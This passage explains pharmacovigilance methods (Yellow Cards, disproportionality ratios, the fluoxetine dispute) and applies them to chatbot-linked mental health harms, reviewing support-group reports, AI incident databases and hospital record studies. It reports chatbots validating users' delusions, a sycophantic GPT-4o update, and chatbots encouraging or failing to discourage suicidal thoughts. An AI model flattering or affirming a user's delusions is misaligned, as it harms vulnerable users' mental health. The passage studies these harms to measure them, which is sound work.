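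In Sydney, the obstetrician William McBride had seen the same pattern among his patients. His letter in *The Lancet* reported severe malformations in about one in five babies whose mothers had taken the drug. It appeared on 16 December 1961, two weeks after thalidomide had left the British market. Both doctors had already warned the company, but according to the James Lind Library's *Thalidomide an unanticipated adverse effect*, withdrawals began only after the popular press disclosed their reports. The epidemic stopped about eight months later, roughly when the last exposed pregnancies would have ended. Vargesson (2015), in *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis*, estimates that over 10,000 children were affected.

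Doctors could link thalidomide to the malformation from a handful of babies because it was visible and rare. If the drug had caused the same number of extra miscarriages instead, they might have missed the link for much longer. Psychosis is more like miscarriage, since many people develop it for reasons unrelated to AI.

Britain responded by setting up a Committee on Safety of Drugs. In 1964 its chairman, Sir Derrick Dunlop, wrote to doctors and dentists asking them to report suspected reactions on a yellow card. The Stationery Office's *Report of an Independent Review of Access to the Yellow Card Scheme* (2004) lists Dunlop's principles. Reporting is voluntary and confidential, doctors should report without delay, and they don't have to show that the drug was the cause. In its first 40 years the scheme received nearly 500,000 spontaneous reports, meaning reports that nobody had requested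 for a study. Patients could not send their own until 2005, according to *Testing Treatments*, although patients and relatives sometimes notice a link first. One mother, for example, suggested that her daughter's rare vaginal tumour might come from diethylstilboestrol, a drug the mother had taken in pregnancy two decades earlier.

### From a report to a warning

Suppose a doctor sees a patient who became psychotic two weeks after starting a new sleeping pill, drug X. She sends in a Yellow Card with the drug, the dates and the reaction. Staff at the regulator record the reaction under a term from a standard medical dictionary so they can count it with similar reports from other doctors. This takes some judgement, because two doctors may describe the same patient differently. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP)* (2017) suggests treating two terms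 as synonyms if a doctor seeing a patient couldn't tell which applied without a specialist's help. Anyone counting chatbot harms would similarly have to decide whether to count "mania" and "psychosis" together.

In the European Union, national regulators and drug companies then send the reports to a shared database, and the World Health Organization collects reports from 150 countries. These databases receive too many reports for anyone to read each one as it arrives, so software searches them, commonly once a month, for drugs and reactions that appear together unusually often.

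When the software flags a drug-reaction pair, someone has to check it. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* (Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues, 2024) describes two main checks. Staff find out whether the drug's official product information already lists the reaction, and they read the individual reports for timing, medical history and other possible causes. Outside researchers often skip the second check, partly because they have to request the written accounts in the American database under freedom of information law.

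If the evidence supports the suspicion, the regulator can add a warning to the label, advise against the drug for certain patients, write to doctors, or withdraw the licence.

### Finding unusual pairs

The search for unusual pairs is called disproportionality analysis. It compares the share of one drug's reports that mention a reaction with the share for all other drugs. The numbers here are invented:

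| | Reports of psychosis | Reports of anything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug X | *a* = 20 | *b* = 480 | 500 |
| All other drugs | *c* = 1,000 | *d* = 99,000 | 100,000 |

Psychosis makes up 4% of the reports about drug X but only 1% of the reports about other drugs. The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) divides one share by the other:

$$\text{PRR} = \frac{a/(a+b)}{c/(c+d)} = \frac{20/500}{1{,}000/100{,}000} = 4$$

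The reporting odds ratio (ROR) uses odds instead of shares:

$$\text{ROR} = \frac{ad}{bc} = \frac{20 \times 99{,}000}{480 \times 1{,}000} \approx 4.1$$

The proportional reporting ratio and the reporting odds ratio have similar values when the reaction makes up a small part of all reports. *The reporting odds ratio and its advantages over the proportional reporting ratio* (2004) argues for the reporting odds ratio because it lets researchers treat the database like a case-control study, which compares how often people with and without a condition had been exposed to something.

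*Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation* (Evans, Waller and Davis, 2001) proposed three minimum conditions for a signal: at least three cases, a PRR of at least 2, and a chi-squared value of at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the counts depart from what chance would produce. Drug X easily meets all three conditions. If psychosis were no more common in its reports than in the rest of the database, about five of the 500 would mention it. Instead 20 do, which gives a chi-squared value of about 42.

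Evans and colleagues applied these conditions to British reports about 15 newly marketed drugs and got 481 signals. Of these, 70% were reactions doctors already knew about, which suggests that the method can find real ones. Another 13% probably came from the disease the drug was treating. The remaining 17%, about 80 signals, needed further investigation. Stricter thresholds would produce fewer false alarms but would also delay or prevent the discovery of some real reactions.

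### Why a high ratio is not a risk

The table doesn't include the number of patients who took drug X, so the 20 cases could have come from ten thousand patients or ten million. A PRR of 4 therefore doesn't mean that the drug makes psychosis four times as likely.

The ratio can also change while the risk stays the same. Suppose a television programme about nausea prompts 1,500 people to report that drug X made them feel sick. The drug now has 2,000 reports, and 20 of them (1%) mention psychosis. The PRR falls from 4 to 1 and the signal disappears, although the number of patients who became psychotic hasn't changed.

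Confounding is a problem here too, because people take drugs for illnesses that have symptoms of their own. *Disproportionality analysis of adverse event signals associated with seven Alzheimer's drugs*, a 2026 study of American reports, tried to remove the effects of the disease but still advised caution about falls and confusion. Both are common in people with Alzheimer's whatever they take.

Researchers disagree about how closely the ratios follow real risks. *New Adverse Drug Reaction Signals from 2017 to 2021* (Loke, Mattishent and Navaneetharaja, 2024) describes two studies of this question. One compared the ratios for 125 adverse effects with the results of systematic reviews and found only a weak correlation. The other found a significant correlation with observational studies, but it used 15 drug reactions that were already well enough established for European regulators to have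 acted on them. The first result is more relevant to a new suspicion, because nobody knows yet whether the suspicion is correct.

Loke and colleagues also followed up 56 suspected new reactions that researchers had published after searches of this kind, and found no study confirming any of them. Some had been in print for less than two years, which left little time for a confirmatory study. But the searches are so easy to run that a researcher can make hundreds of comparisons and publish the few that look striking, some of which will be due to chance.

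### How well the system works

Most suspected reactions never reach a database. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006) pooled 37 studies from 12 countries in which researchers searched intensively for reactions and then checked how many had been reported. The median share that went unreported was 94%. Even for specific, serious reactions to particular drugs, it was 85%.

Under-reporting varies too much for the number of reports to give a reliable estimate of the number of cases. If 94% of cases are missing, the 20 reports about drug X would stand for about 330 patients. But in the middle half of the studies, the missing share ranged from 82% to 98%, which would give anything from about 110 patients to 1,000. Under-reporting distorts ratios less than counts. The PRR would stay the same if doctors failed to report every kind of reaction to every drug equally often, but in practice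 they are more likely to report some reactions than others.

The reports that do get through are more reliable than their reputation suggests. Venning (1982), in *Validity of anecdotal reports of suspected adverse drug reactions*, followed up 47 anecdotal first reports of suspected reactions published in four leading medical journals in 1963. Eighteen years later, 35 of them were clearly correct. Most of those had been convincing from the start because, for example, patients had collapsed immediately after receiving the drug or had fallen ill again when they took it a second time. Later evidence had confirmed only seven of the 19 reports that weren't convincing at first.

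The other 12 may still have been right. Eight described rare conditions, mostly blood disorders, that nobody had since reported in print with the same drug. The remaining four were common problems, such as hair loss in women on the contraceptive pill. More women did report hair loss, but many women lose hair anyway, so the reports could not show that the pill caused it. Chatbot delusions mostly resemble this last group. Even the seven confirmed suspicions could take years to settle. After the first report of a heart attack in a woman on the pill, it took seven years for a study to support the link and 13 for doctors in general to accept it.

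A later study of case reports had results that look much worse. Loke and others took 63 suspected reactions first described in five medical journals in 1997 and looked for follow-up research about six years later. They found no detailed evaluation of 52, so most of the suspicions had been neither confirmed nor refuted. Controlled studies supported only three. The results of the two studies aren't directly comparable, because Venning counted a report as correct if its own evidence was convincing, whereas Loke's team looked for later research. Some warnings still reached doctors, because one British drug reference had added 15 of the reactions, only one of which had been confirmed.

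Sometimes one good case is enough. Aronson and Hauben (2006), in *Anecdotes that provide definitive evidence*, identify four kinds of reaction that need no further study to establish the cause:

- The damage consists of the drug itself, as when a kidney stone is made mostly of the medicine triamterene.
- The injury is in a place or pattern that points to the drug, such as mouth ulcers from aspirin applied there.
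- A physical test demonstrates the damage, as when a skin patch containing the drug reacts under ultraviolet light.
- The patient has an infection from the same organism that is in the product.

All four rely on physical evidence. Re-running a jailbreak prompt comes close to the third kind, but there is no comparable test for a delusion.

Regulators often act without definitive evidence. Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016), in *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, found that in 71% of withdrawals the best evidence available was at the level of case reports. They also worked out how long the steps had taken:

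| Median interval | All 462 products | Launched after 1960 |
|---|---|---|
| Launch to first report of the reaction | 8 years | 4 years |
| First report to first withdrawal | 6 years | 3 years |
| Launch to first withdrawal | 18 years | 10 years |

The improvement after 1960 is probably smaller than it looks, because the study covered withdrawals only up to 2013. A drug launched in 2005 could appear in it only if regulators or the company withdrew it within eight years, so slower withdrawals of recent drugs are missing. An early first report did not lead to quicker action afterwards. Countries often disagreed, and 39% of the products were withdrawn in only one country. These figures leave out suspicions that proved wrong and drugs that stayed on sale with a new warning, so they can't show how long a typical report takes to resolve.

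### Fluoxetine and suicidal thoughts

The closest psychiatric parallel to chatbot delusions is probably the dispute over fluoxetine (Prozac), an antidepressant that went on sale in the United States in 1988. In February 1990, the psychiatrist Martin Teicher and two colleagues described six depressed patients who had developed intense, violent suicidal thoughts within two to seven weeks of starting the drug.

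Depression was the obvious confounder, since it causes suicidal thoughts on its own. Teicher argued that the patients hadn't been seriously suicidal shortly before they started fluoxetine, and that these thoughts were unlike anything they had experienced on other drugs. In 1991 two other clinicians described three patients who had attempted suicide while taking fluoxetine and later took it again. All three again developed severe restlessness, which they said had driven them to attempt suicide. Venning had accepted this kind of rechallenge as convincing.

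By then the subject was widely covered in the news. People had filed lawsuits and given television interviews, and a group founded by the Church of Scientology was campaigning to have the drug banned. Reports to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American drug regulator, increased after the publicity. Such an increase is called stimulated reporting, and it can badly distort a ratio. If a news story about psychosis prompted 30 more psychosis reports for the invented drug X, its PRR would rise from 4 to about 9.4, even if no additional patient had become ill.

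Reports prompted by news coverage may still contain good evidence, though, because the coverage can lead doctors to report real cases they would otherwise have kept to themselves. *Adverse reactions and the community* (Teeling-Smith, 1982) describes how growing publicity in Britain about the side effects of benoxaprofen, an arthritis drug, "undoubtedly hastened reporting". The authorities eventually had 3,500 reports, including 61 deaths associated with the drug. They suspended its licence in August 1982.

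Eli Lilly, the manufacturer of fluoxetine, pooled 17 clinical trials with about 3,000 patients and found no increase in suicidal thoughts or acts. In September 1991 an FDA advisory committee agreed that there was no credible evidence of a link. But companies had designed those trials to test whether the drug relieved depression, not to study suicidal behaviour, and had run them mainly in adults.

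Regulators in Britain and the United States returned to the question in 2003, when they looked at trials of a similar drug, paroxetine, in children and teenagers. The FDA then had outside experts reclassify possible suicidal events across many antidepressant trials, using one set of definitions and without knowing who had taken an antidepressant. In 24 trials with more than 4,400 young patients, about 4% of those on an antidepressant had suicidal thoughts or behaviour, compared with 2% of those on a placebo. None of the patients died by suicide. In October 2004 the FDA ordered a boxed warning, its most prominent kind, for all antidepressants. The warning came more than 14 years after Teicher's case reports.

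Among 50 young patients, that effect amounts to two cases instead of one, a difference no doctor could have measured from experience. The trials also changed who was thought to be at risk. Later analyses found a possible increase in adults under 25, no increase in older adults, and a lower risk in people over 65. Teicher had been right that an antidepressant could make some people suicidal. But the trials can't establish whether fluoxetine did so in any of the six patients, most of whom were older than the group in which the risk later appeared.

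The warning may also have done some harm. Doctors prescribed fewer antidepressants to young people afterwards, and researchers still argue about whether more young people went without treatment they needed. A prominent warning about chatbots could similarly deter people who get some benefit from them, which is a reason to find out who is at risk before warning everyone.

### Where the comparison with chatbots breaks down

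Chatbots and new drugs raise some of the same problems. Both reach far more people than the developer tested them on, rare harms become apparent only after release, and the people harmed often had other reasons to fall ill. The first evidence for both is usually anecdotal. *Identification of adverse reactions to new drugs* (Venning, 1983) traced the discovery of 18 important drug reactions and found that almost all the first alerts were anecdotes.

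If a drug's side effect appears mainly at high doses, that is good evidence that the drug causes it. A chatbot has no dose, and hours of use are a poor substitute, because ten hours of help with a spreadsheet is not the same exposure as ten hours of talk about a secret mission. An illness such as mania can also increase hours of use, whereas a patient prescribed one tablet a day is less likely to take more because of a side effect.

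Chatbots also have no prescriber. A doctor who prescribes a drug knows the patient is taking it, may see the patient again, and has a professional duty to report a suspected reaction. The lack of a prescriber affects warnings as well as reports, because a regulator has no prescribers to write to about a chatbot's risks. But the company can show every user a warning the same day.

A drug's formula usually stays the same for years, while a chatbot can change overnight under the same name. Ms. A's two episodes involved different models on one account. A report that mentions only "ChatGPT" may therefore be impossible to match to a version, and a count covering a whole year could hide a few bad weeks. One partial solution comes from the European Medicines Agency, which recommends watching for sudden changes in the number of reports about a product because they can reveal a faulty batch. It also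 warns that publicity can cause a similar rise, which makes the ChatGPT reports from spring 2025 hard to interpret.

Disproportionality analysis would be hard to apply to chatbots. It needs reports about many products and many kinds of harm, whereas a support group for people with delusions collects reports of only one kind. The group's forms could fill cell *a* of the table and perhaps *c*, but not the others. With a complete database of chatbot complaints, the method could show that one product stands out from its competitors, but it could still miss a harm that they all share. If every chatbot caused delusions equally often, delusions would make up a similar share of the reports about each one, and every PRR would be close to 1. The method works for drugs because most other drugs in the database don't cause the reaction in question.

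Evidence about exposure could be much better for chatbots than for drugs. Companies know how many people use their products, while the Yellow Card scheme has never had an exact count of the patients taking a given medicine. There is also usually a written, dated record of each user's exposure, though investigators can see it only if the user or the company is willing to share it. Lenz had to rely on what mothers remembered taking months earlier.

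## Pooled reports of AI harm

The nearest thing to a Yellow Card for chatbots is a web form run by the Human Line Project, Etienne Brisson's support group. People fill it in when they think a chatbot has harmed their mental health or that of someone they know. In September 2026 a team led by Hamilton Morrin at King's College London published *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use*, an analysis of the responses.

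### The 185 reports

The form received 237 responses between August 2025 and February 2026. The group removed names and contact details before passing the responses to the researchers, who discarded duplicates and those with too little detail. That left 95 people describing their own experience and 90 describing someone else's, usually a close relative's or partner's. Two raters with clinical experience coded each report, marking features such as delusions or lost sleep as present, possibly mentioned, not mentioned or explicitly absent. Morrin settled their disagreements.

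Delusions were clearly present in 102 of the 185 reports. More than half of these involved grandiose beliefs, and the most common theme was that the AI was conscious. In 50 of the 102, the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs. The true number is probably higher. Only three of the 185 reports clearly described a chatbot challenging a belief, so most of the other 52 probably left out how the chatbot had replied. Four of the second-hand reports described a death by suicide.

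The raters often disagreed about whether a report described a delusion. Before Morrin stepped in, they had given the same answer 70.8% of the time, but two people guessing would also agree sometimes. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means the raters agreed no more often than expected by chance, and 1 means they always agreed. For delusions it was 0.52, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 39% agreement and that the raters got roughly halfway from there to perfect agreement. The researchers attributed the limited agreement to short accounts that didn't always say how firmly the person held a belief. A different pair of raters might have arrived at a number noticeably different from 102.

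Relatives and friends described loss of insight in 60% of their reports, compared with 22% of reports from users themselves. One would expect this gap if people who are still deluded rarely report harm. The second-hand reports may also describe worse cases, since families are more likely to look for help when things have gone badly wrong. Neither percentage is a good estimate of how often users lose insight.

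Some other differences come partly from the form. The second-hand version asked directly whether the person had become isolated, and 84% of those reports described isolation, compared with 31% of first-hand ones. It didn't ask about earlier diagnoses, and only 9% of second-hand reports mentioned a psychiatric diagnosis, compared with 55% of first-hand reports. The pooled figure for previous mental illness, 32%, is therefore almost certainly too low. The missing question may also help explain why relatives and friends were more likely to describe a new illness. The first-hand figure is a better starting point for any argument from these reports that chatbots make healthy people ill.

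The figure for lost sleep has the same problem. Lost sleep appears in only 16% of the reports, although at least four of the six patients in the published case reports on AI delusions had slept very little. The second-hand form had no question about sleep, so a report that doesn't mention lost sleep is weak evidence that the person was sleeping.

Eighty-six reports included a start date for the harm, most between April and September 2025. OpenAI released its sycophantic GPT-4o update and expanded ChatGPT's memory that April, but publicity about chatbot delusions also began that spring, and the number of users was growing.

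The researchers call their findings "preliminary signal detection". They couldn't verify the reports or anyone's diagnosis, the accounts were retrospective, and everyone who filled in the form wanted to report harm. The reports are good evidence that this harm deserves investigation, and they suggest what to ask about, but they can't establish a cause, and there is no denominator for calculating a rate. Adding them to the cases in newspapers and journals risks counting some people twice, because the names have been removed and it is hard to tell who appears in both.

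### Databases built from news

Incident databases cover a much wider range of harms from AI systems, including chatbots and self-driving cars. Volunteers send the AI Incident Database links, mostly to news articles, and human editors turn them into entries. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) found in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that the database held 1,460 incidents and had received 5,866 submissions, 84% of them from 123 named contributors. Its contents therefore depend heavily on what a small group of people reads.

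In *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, Atherton and McGregor (2026) explain that the database records public allegations of harm or near harm and doesn't rule on every factual claim. The entry on Stein-Erik Soelberg is therefore titled *ChatGPT Allegedly Reinforced Delusions Before Greenwich, Connecticut Murder-Suicide*. In *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2026) surveys 109 entries added between February and April 2026 and warns that they don't all describe events from those months.

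The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, collects its entries automatically. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service that processes over 150,000 articles a day first groups those about the same event. Language models then sort the AI-related events into incidents (where AI has led to harm), hazards (where it plausibly could), and unrelated news. A jailbreak that nobody had used to hurt anyone would be a hazard at most. In 2025 the OECD used OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini for this sorting, including for news stories about GPT-4o itself.

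The OECD doesn't independently verify the stories. It adds new articles to an entry for only four days, and later coverage of the same event is likely to become a separate entry. A death, a lawsuit months later and the eventual settlement could easily count as three incidents. This is one reason the monitor is so much larger, with 9,218 incidents by the time Mengesha and colleagues wrote.

Entries in these databases don't each correspond to one person. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Found to Reinforce Delusions and Encourage Harmful Behavior* (2026) covers a test in which researchers fed simulated psychosis scenarios to five chatbots. No patient was involved, but the OECD monitor's automatic explanation was that chatbot use had "directly led to harm". Of the OECD's other entries, *Stanford Study Finds AI Chatbots Encouraged Self-Harm and Reinforced Delusions* (2026) comes from a study of 19 users'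 chat logs, and *AI Chatbots Linked to Psychosis, Suicides, and Mental Health Crises* (2025) puts dozens of cases into a single record.

The other database, the AI Incident Database, has the same difficulty. Its *chatbot users experiencing suicidal ideation* page lists "Large-Scale Mental Health Crises" as one incident and the suicide of a 23-year-old Texan as another. It also files some later cases as "variants" of the first one reported, so a harm can become more common without adding entries. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) had already discussed ambiguities of this kind. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) found that there was still no consensus on what counts as an incident.

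### A test against compulsory reports

California offers a rare chance to check the news-based AI Incident Database against mandatory reports. Companies testing self-driving cars on the state's public roads must report collisions within ten days, as well as how many miles the cars have driven. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the monthly collision reports with the self-driving incidents in the database.

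The correlation between the two counts was 0.123. A correlation of 1 would mean that they rose and fell exactly in step, and 0 would mean no linear relationship. Squaring 0.123 shows that the number of collisions accounted for only about 1.5% of the month-to-month variation in the database. Because news coverage takes time, Abraham and colleagues also shifted one series against the other. The highest correlation, with the database running two months behind, was only 0.199 and not statistically significant.

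They also sorted each month into one of six phases, such as "rapid expansion", once using the database and once using the collision reports. The two classifications matched in 13 of 85 months (15.3%), compared with 9.7% expected by chance. This gives a kappa of 0.062, which is close to no agreement beyond chance.

The comparison put the database at some disadvantage. The database had no self-driving incidents in 46 of those months. That phase never occurred in the collision reports, so those months couldn't match. A third of the remaining 39 months matched. The database also covers places outside California, and minor scrapes must be reported to the regulator but rarely make the news. With at most four incidents a month, random variation alone would have kept the correlation low.

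The robotaxi company Cruise suspended operations in October 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Its reported collisions fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. But the AI Incident Database's count of self-driving incidents rose slightly over the next six months, because the story got so much coverage. The rise was small enough to be chance, but an official watching only the database would not have known that Cruise's cars were off the road.

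Self-driving incidents took an average of 170 days to reach a news report, compared with 17 days for deepfakes, which are fake images, audio or video made with AI. The median delay for deepfakes after 2021 was one day, but comparing that with the 170-day mean would exaggerate the difference, because a few very late articles can raise a mean a great deal while hardly affecting a median.

A deepfake often becomes public as soon as somebody posts it, while a delusion that grows in a private chat can stay hidden for longer. The Danish student contacted a journalist only about six months after he left hospital. Both of these lags to first news report cover only cases that made the news, so a short lag doesn't mean that a database catches most cases.

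No regulator counts deepfakes, so Abraham and colleagues used the number of "stars", or bookmarks, on eight popular code projects as a substitute for the number of people making them. After they adjusted for stars and public interest, the risk appeared to jump in March 2022, before the raw count of incidents surged in 2023. In 2025 the count reached its highest level, 13.2 incidents a month, but the adjusted risk was back near its long-term average because the number of stars had grown so much. The adjusted figures therefore depend heavily on stars, which don't show whether anyone used the software, let alone used it to deceive someone.

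Even so, people want firm statements from these databases. Abraham and colleagues recount that an informal post on the AI Incident Database's blog described deepfake fraud as "a default business model". The post summarised entries that the database had drawn mostly from the news. Four days later, a Guardian headline attributed a similar claim to a "study".

Abraham and colleagues conclude that experts should read the entries instead of relying on a formula. Using only the database, they picked out Waymo's arrival in California, Cruise's expansion and Cruise's exit. They already knew that history, so this wasn't a blind test, but it suggests that these collections are better for finding and reading cases than for counting them.

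### Why the ratio doesn't work yet

Chatbots don't yet have the common pool of reports, covering many products and many kinds of harm, that disproportionality analysis needs.

The Human Line Project's reports are too alike for this, and even their counts by product are hard to interpret. ChatGPT appears in 126 of the 185 reports, Character.AI in 15, Gemini in eight and Replika in one. ChatGPT may lead because more people use it. The single Replika report doesn't show that the product's users are safe, since people who depend on an AI companion may not think a group known for delusions is for them.

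Complaints to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) have a more suitable mix. Gizmodo's *‘This Was Trauma by Simulation’* describes 93 complaints about ChatGPT from one year. Some were about delusions, but others were about cancelling a subscription, a puppy that got sick after its owner followed feeding advice, and skin burned while cleaning a washing machine. FedScoop's *Consumer complaints to FTC on AI tools* reports about 200 complaints against several companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

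Two hundred complaints are far too few to compare companies reliably. If a smaller company had ten complaints and one mentioned a delusion, that one complaint would put delusions at 10% of its total. This is why Evans and colleagues required at least three cases before calling anything a signal.

The FTC also removed identifying details before releasing the complaints, so outsiders can't check them. One, from Washington state, gives an exact count of 71 exchanges in 57 minutes. But it is also described in its own text as "admissible testimony from within the system itself", which suggests that a chatbot wrote at least part of it. Someone who relies on an agreeable chatbot may well ask it to help with the complaint, and it is likely to make the case sound stronger.

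The incident databases cover many products and harms, but calculating the ratio from them would mostly show which combinations of product and harm interest journalists. A 2026 OECD paper, *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, more cautiously tracks the share of coverage each of 14 themes receives, though a theme's share can fall while the number of people harmed rises.

*Generative AI Chatbots Could Take Over Our Emotional Lives* calls for a public register where health professionals, users and relatives could report harm from chatbots, as they can for drugs. This would help if people knew about the register. Reiter, in *Real-world safety and harms from patient-facing LLMs*, points out that most people have never heard of the Human Line Project or the AI Incident Database, and so won't report anything to them. The ratio would work only if the register accepted routine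 complaints as well as alarming ones.

### Asking a narrower question

To work with poor data in the meantime, Mengesha and colleagues suggest that an analyst write a "monitoring question" before counting anything. The question specifies who or what is at risk, what exposes them to the harm, which event counts as harm, and over what period.

Their worked example is the number of conversations per calendar year in which an American user seeks support from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm and the chatbot encourages such thoughts or fails to discourage them.

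The databases were little help. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, but only six of the 12 were about individual people. The rest were safety tests and broad summaries. The OECD monitor produced 77 matches for 2025, but only three separate cases were left after the researchers removed summaries and duplicates.

They therefore built an estimate from other public figures. They multiplied the estimated number of American chatbot users by 0.15%, the share of ChatGPT's weekly users who OpenAI says show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Then they applied OpenAI's own ratings of how often its models responded badly in difficult conversations of this kind.

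| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking support | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times as many |
| Conversations with a bad response | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times as many |
| Share with a bad response | 60% | 33% | Down by almost half |

Mengesha and colleagues class the trend as "mitigating", meaning that exposure is growing while harm per exposure falls, although the second row on its own makes chatbots look increasingly dangerous. If exposure and harm per exposure were both rising, they would call the trend "escalating". They give "mitigating" a probability of 58.6%, with a 31.6% chance that the trend is too uncertain to classify, but these percentages depend on rough guesses about the size of the errors.

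The estimate relies almost entirely on OpenAI's figures, which Mengesha and colleagues applied to every chatbot and to both years. The improvement in the last row is therefore OpenAI's account of its own models. The table also can't show how many of the users who received bad responses went on to hurt themselves.

Annual totals also don't show changes within each year. On the paper's assumptions, there were about 31,000 bad responses a week in January 2024 and 29,000 in December 2025, although the number of users had grown sevenfold. The weekly number must have climbed well above both figures between those dates, then dropped when OpenAI changed its models in the second half of 2025. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect a reversal like this.

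The framework's best feature is that it lets an analyst give no answer. Mengesha and colleagues label the trend in deepfake scams unclassifiable because nobody knows how many attempts there are. Abraham and colleagues had called deepfakes in general "endemic", using stars as the denominator, even though three people contributed to both papers. Declining to answer seems better when the denominator is that weak.

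For delusions, a monitoring question might be how many American adults who use a chatbot every day are admitted to hospital with a first episode of psychosis each year. Answering it would require both hospitals' records of who was admitted and chatbot companies' records of who was a daily user.

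## Searches of patient records

Two research teams, one in Denmark and one in Tennessee, have searched hospital records for patients whom chatbots may have harmed. Doctors and nurses write notes to treat a patient, so the notes are less one-sided than the Human Line Project's forms. But neither hospital system routinely asked patients about chatbots, so most patients' use probably went unrecorded.

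### Central Denmark

Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who had predicted chatbot delusions in 2023, released the first of these studies with Sidse Godske Olsen and Christian Jon Reinecke-Tellefsen as a preprint in November 2025. *Potentially harmful consequences of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot use* covers the public psychiatric services of a region with about 1.4 million inhabitants. Between 1 September 2022 and 12 June 2025, 53,974 patients had contact with these services, and staff wrote 10.7 million notes. The team searched the notes for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 likely misspellings suggested by ChatGPT, such as "ChatGBT".

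Only 181 notes, about one in 59,000, contained any of the 22 terms, and they concerned 126 patients. Olsen and Reinecke-Tellefsen read the notes independently, looking for signs that a chatbot might have contributed to a patient's symptoms, and settled their disagreements by discussion. They found such signs in the notes of 38 patients. The main problem was delusions in 11 of these patients, suicidal thoughts or self-harm in six, and an eating disorder in five. The remaining 16 fell into seven smaller categories, including mania and obsessive-compulsive symptoms.

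Privacy rules kept the team from describing any of the 38 patients in detail, so outsiders can't judge the evidence as they can in Ms. A's case. Still, delusions weren't the main problem for 27 of the 38, contrary to the impression left by the press. Some patients had used a chatbot to count calories or look for suicide methods, and a study of "AI psychosis" alone would have missed them.

The notes also described 32 patients who used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, such as understanding their symptoms or feeling less lonely, and 20 who used them for practical tasks. Companionship is the hardest of these uses to classify. Some Replika users called the app a lifeline while others became dependent on it, and a brief note that a patient enjoys talking to ChatGPT can't show whether the chatbot will help the patient or lead to dependence. The search terms left out Replika and Character.AI,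 so the study provides little evidence about companion apps.

The search window closed one day before the New York Times story of 13 June 2025. Rolling Stone's story had appeared more than five weeks earlier and may have influenced the last notes, but most of the period came before any such publicity. Signs of harm were therefore probably in the region's files before most of the press coverage, but nobody had compiled them. Stimulated reporting is a much weaker explanation for these notes than for the support group's forms. However, the researchers read the notes after the coverage had begun, and that coverage could have influenced which ones they judged to show harm.

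Mentions of chatbots became more common over the period. In Aarhus University's *New research*, Østergaard attributes part of the increase to staff becoming more aware of the technology.

### Vanderbilt

Clinicians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center searched their patient records after seeing more patients with AI-related delusions, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026). A hospital that investigates because its staff noticed a cluster may well have more cases than a typical hospital.

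Bergson and colleagues searched the records of 215,712 patients who had received mental health care there since 1 December 2022. The published paper gives 15 April 2026 as the end of the search, while the preprint, *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, gives 1 April. The patient counts are the same in both, so the discrepancy hardly matters. The team kept only patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder whose notes mentioned AI in a relevant way. That left 73 people, whom two raters sorted into three groups:

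| Group | Patients | In a first psychotic episode |
|---|---|---|
| "AI psychosis": chatbot use that worsened psychosis | 28 | 17 (61%) |
| Delusions about AI, with no chatbot use recorded | 28 | 8 (29%) |
| Neutral use, such as looking for recipes | 17 | 3 (18%) |

Bergson and colleagues suggest that people in the early phase of a psychotic illness may be especially vulnerable. The two comparison groups make this more convincing than the 61% alone would. Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, told Psychiatric News that such patients find their first symptoms confusing and are "hungry for answers". If she is right, the illness often comes first and leads patients to use a chatbot, which then makes the illness worse.

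Another possible explanation is that doctors ask different patients different questions. A doctor seeing someone in a first episode will probably ask what has changed in the past few weeks, and may hear about the chatbot. The same doctor has less reason to ask a patient who has had schizophrenia for twenty years. Age could also account for some of the difference between the AI psychosis group, whose median age was 27.5, and the group with delusions about AI, whose median was 36.5. It is a poor explanation for the difference from the neutral group, whose median was 29.

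The raters also judged the chatbot's role in each case. They called it an amplifier in 18 of the 28 cases (64%), meaning it had worsened symptoms the patient already had. They classed it as the object of the delusion in six cases and a catalyst in three, and one case fitted none of the roles.

Bergson and colleagues called a chatbot a catalyst only if it set off symptoms in "previously healthy" people, which helps explain why they counted just three catalysts when 17 of the 28 patients were in a first psychotic episode. Of the 28, 25 had a history of psychiatric medication and 16 had previously been in a psychiatric hospital, so at least five of the first-episode patients must have been in hospital earlier for some other psychiatric problem. Ms. A had a history of depression and anxiety, so hers wouldn't qualify as a catalyst case even if ChatGPT had been the whole cause of her psychosis.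 The small number of catalysts is therefore weak evidence that chatbots rarely trigger a first psychosis.

The raters found no cases of a chatbot co-authoring a delusion, probably because they were working from doctors' notes. It is hard to tell whether a chatbot helped to develop a delusional story without reading the conversation. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how patients use chatbots, points out that some patients tell their doctor that they use a chatbot but not what they said to it, which deprives the doctor of clinical evidence.

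The raters agreed on the role 83.3% of the time, but they would often have agreed by chance because most cases were amplifiers. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be about 0.7 if each rater used the roles in roughly the final proportions. The kappa for delusions in the Human Line Project's reports was 0.52.

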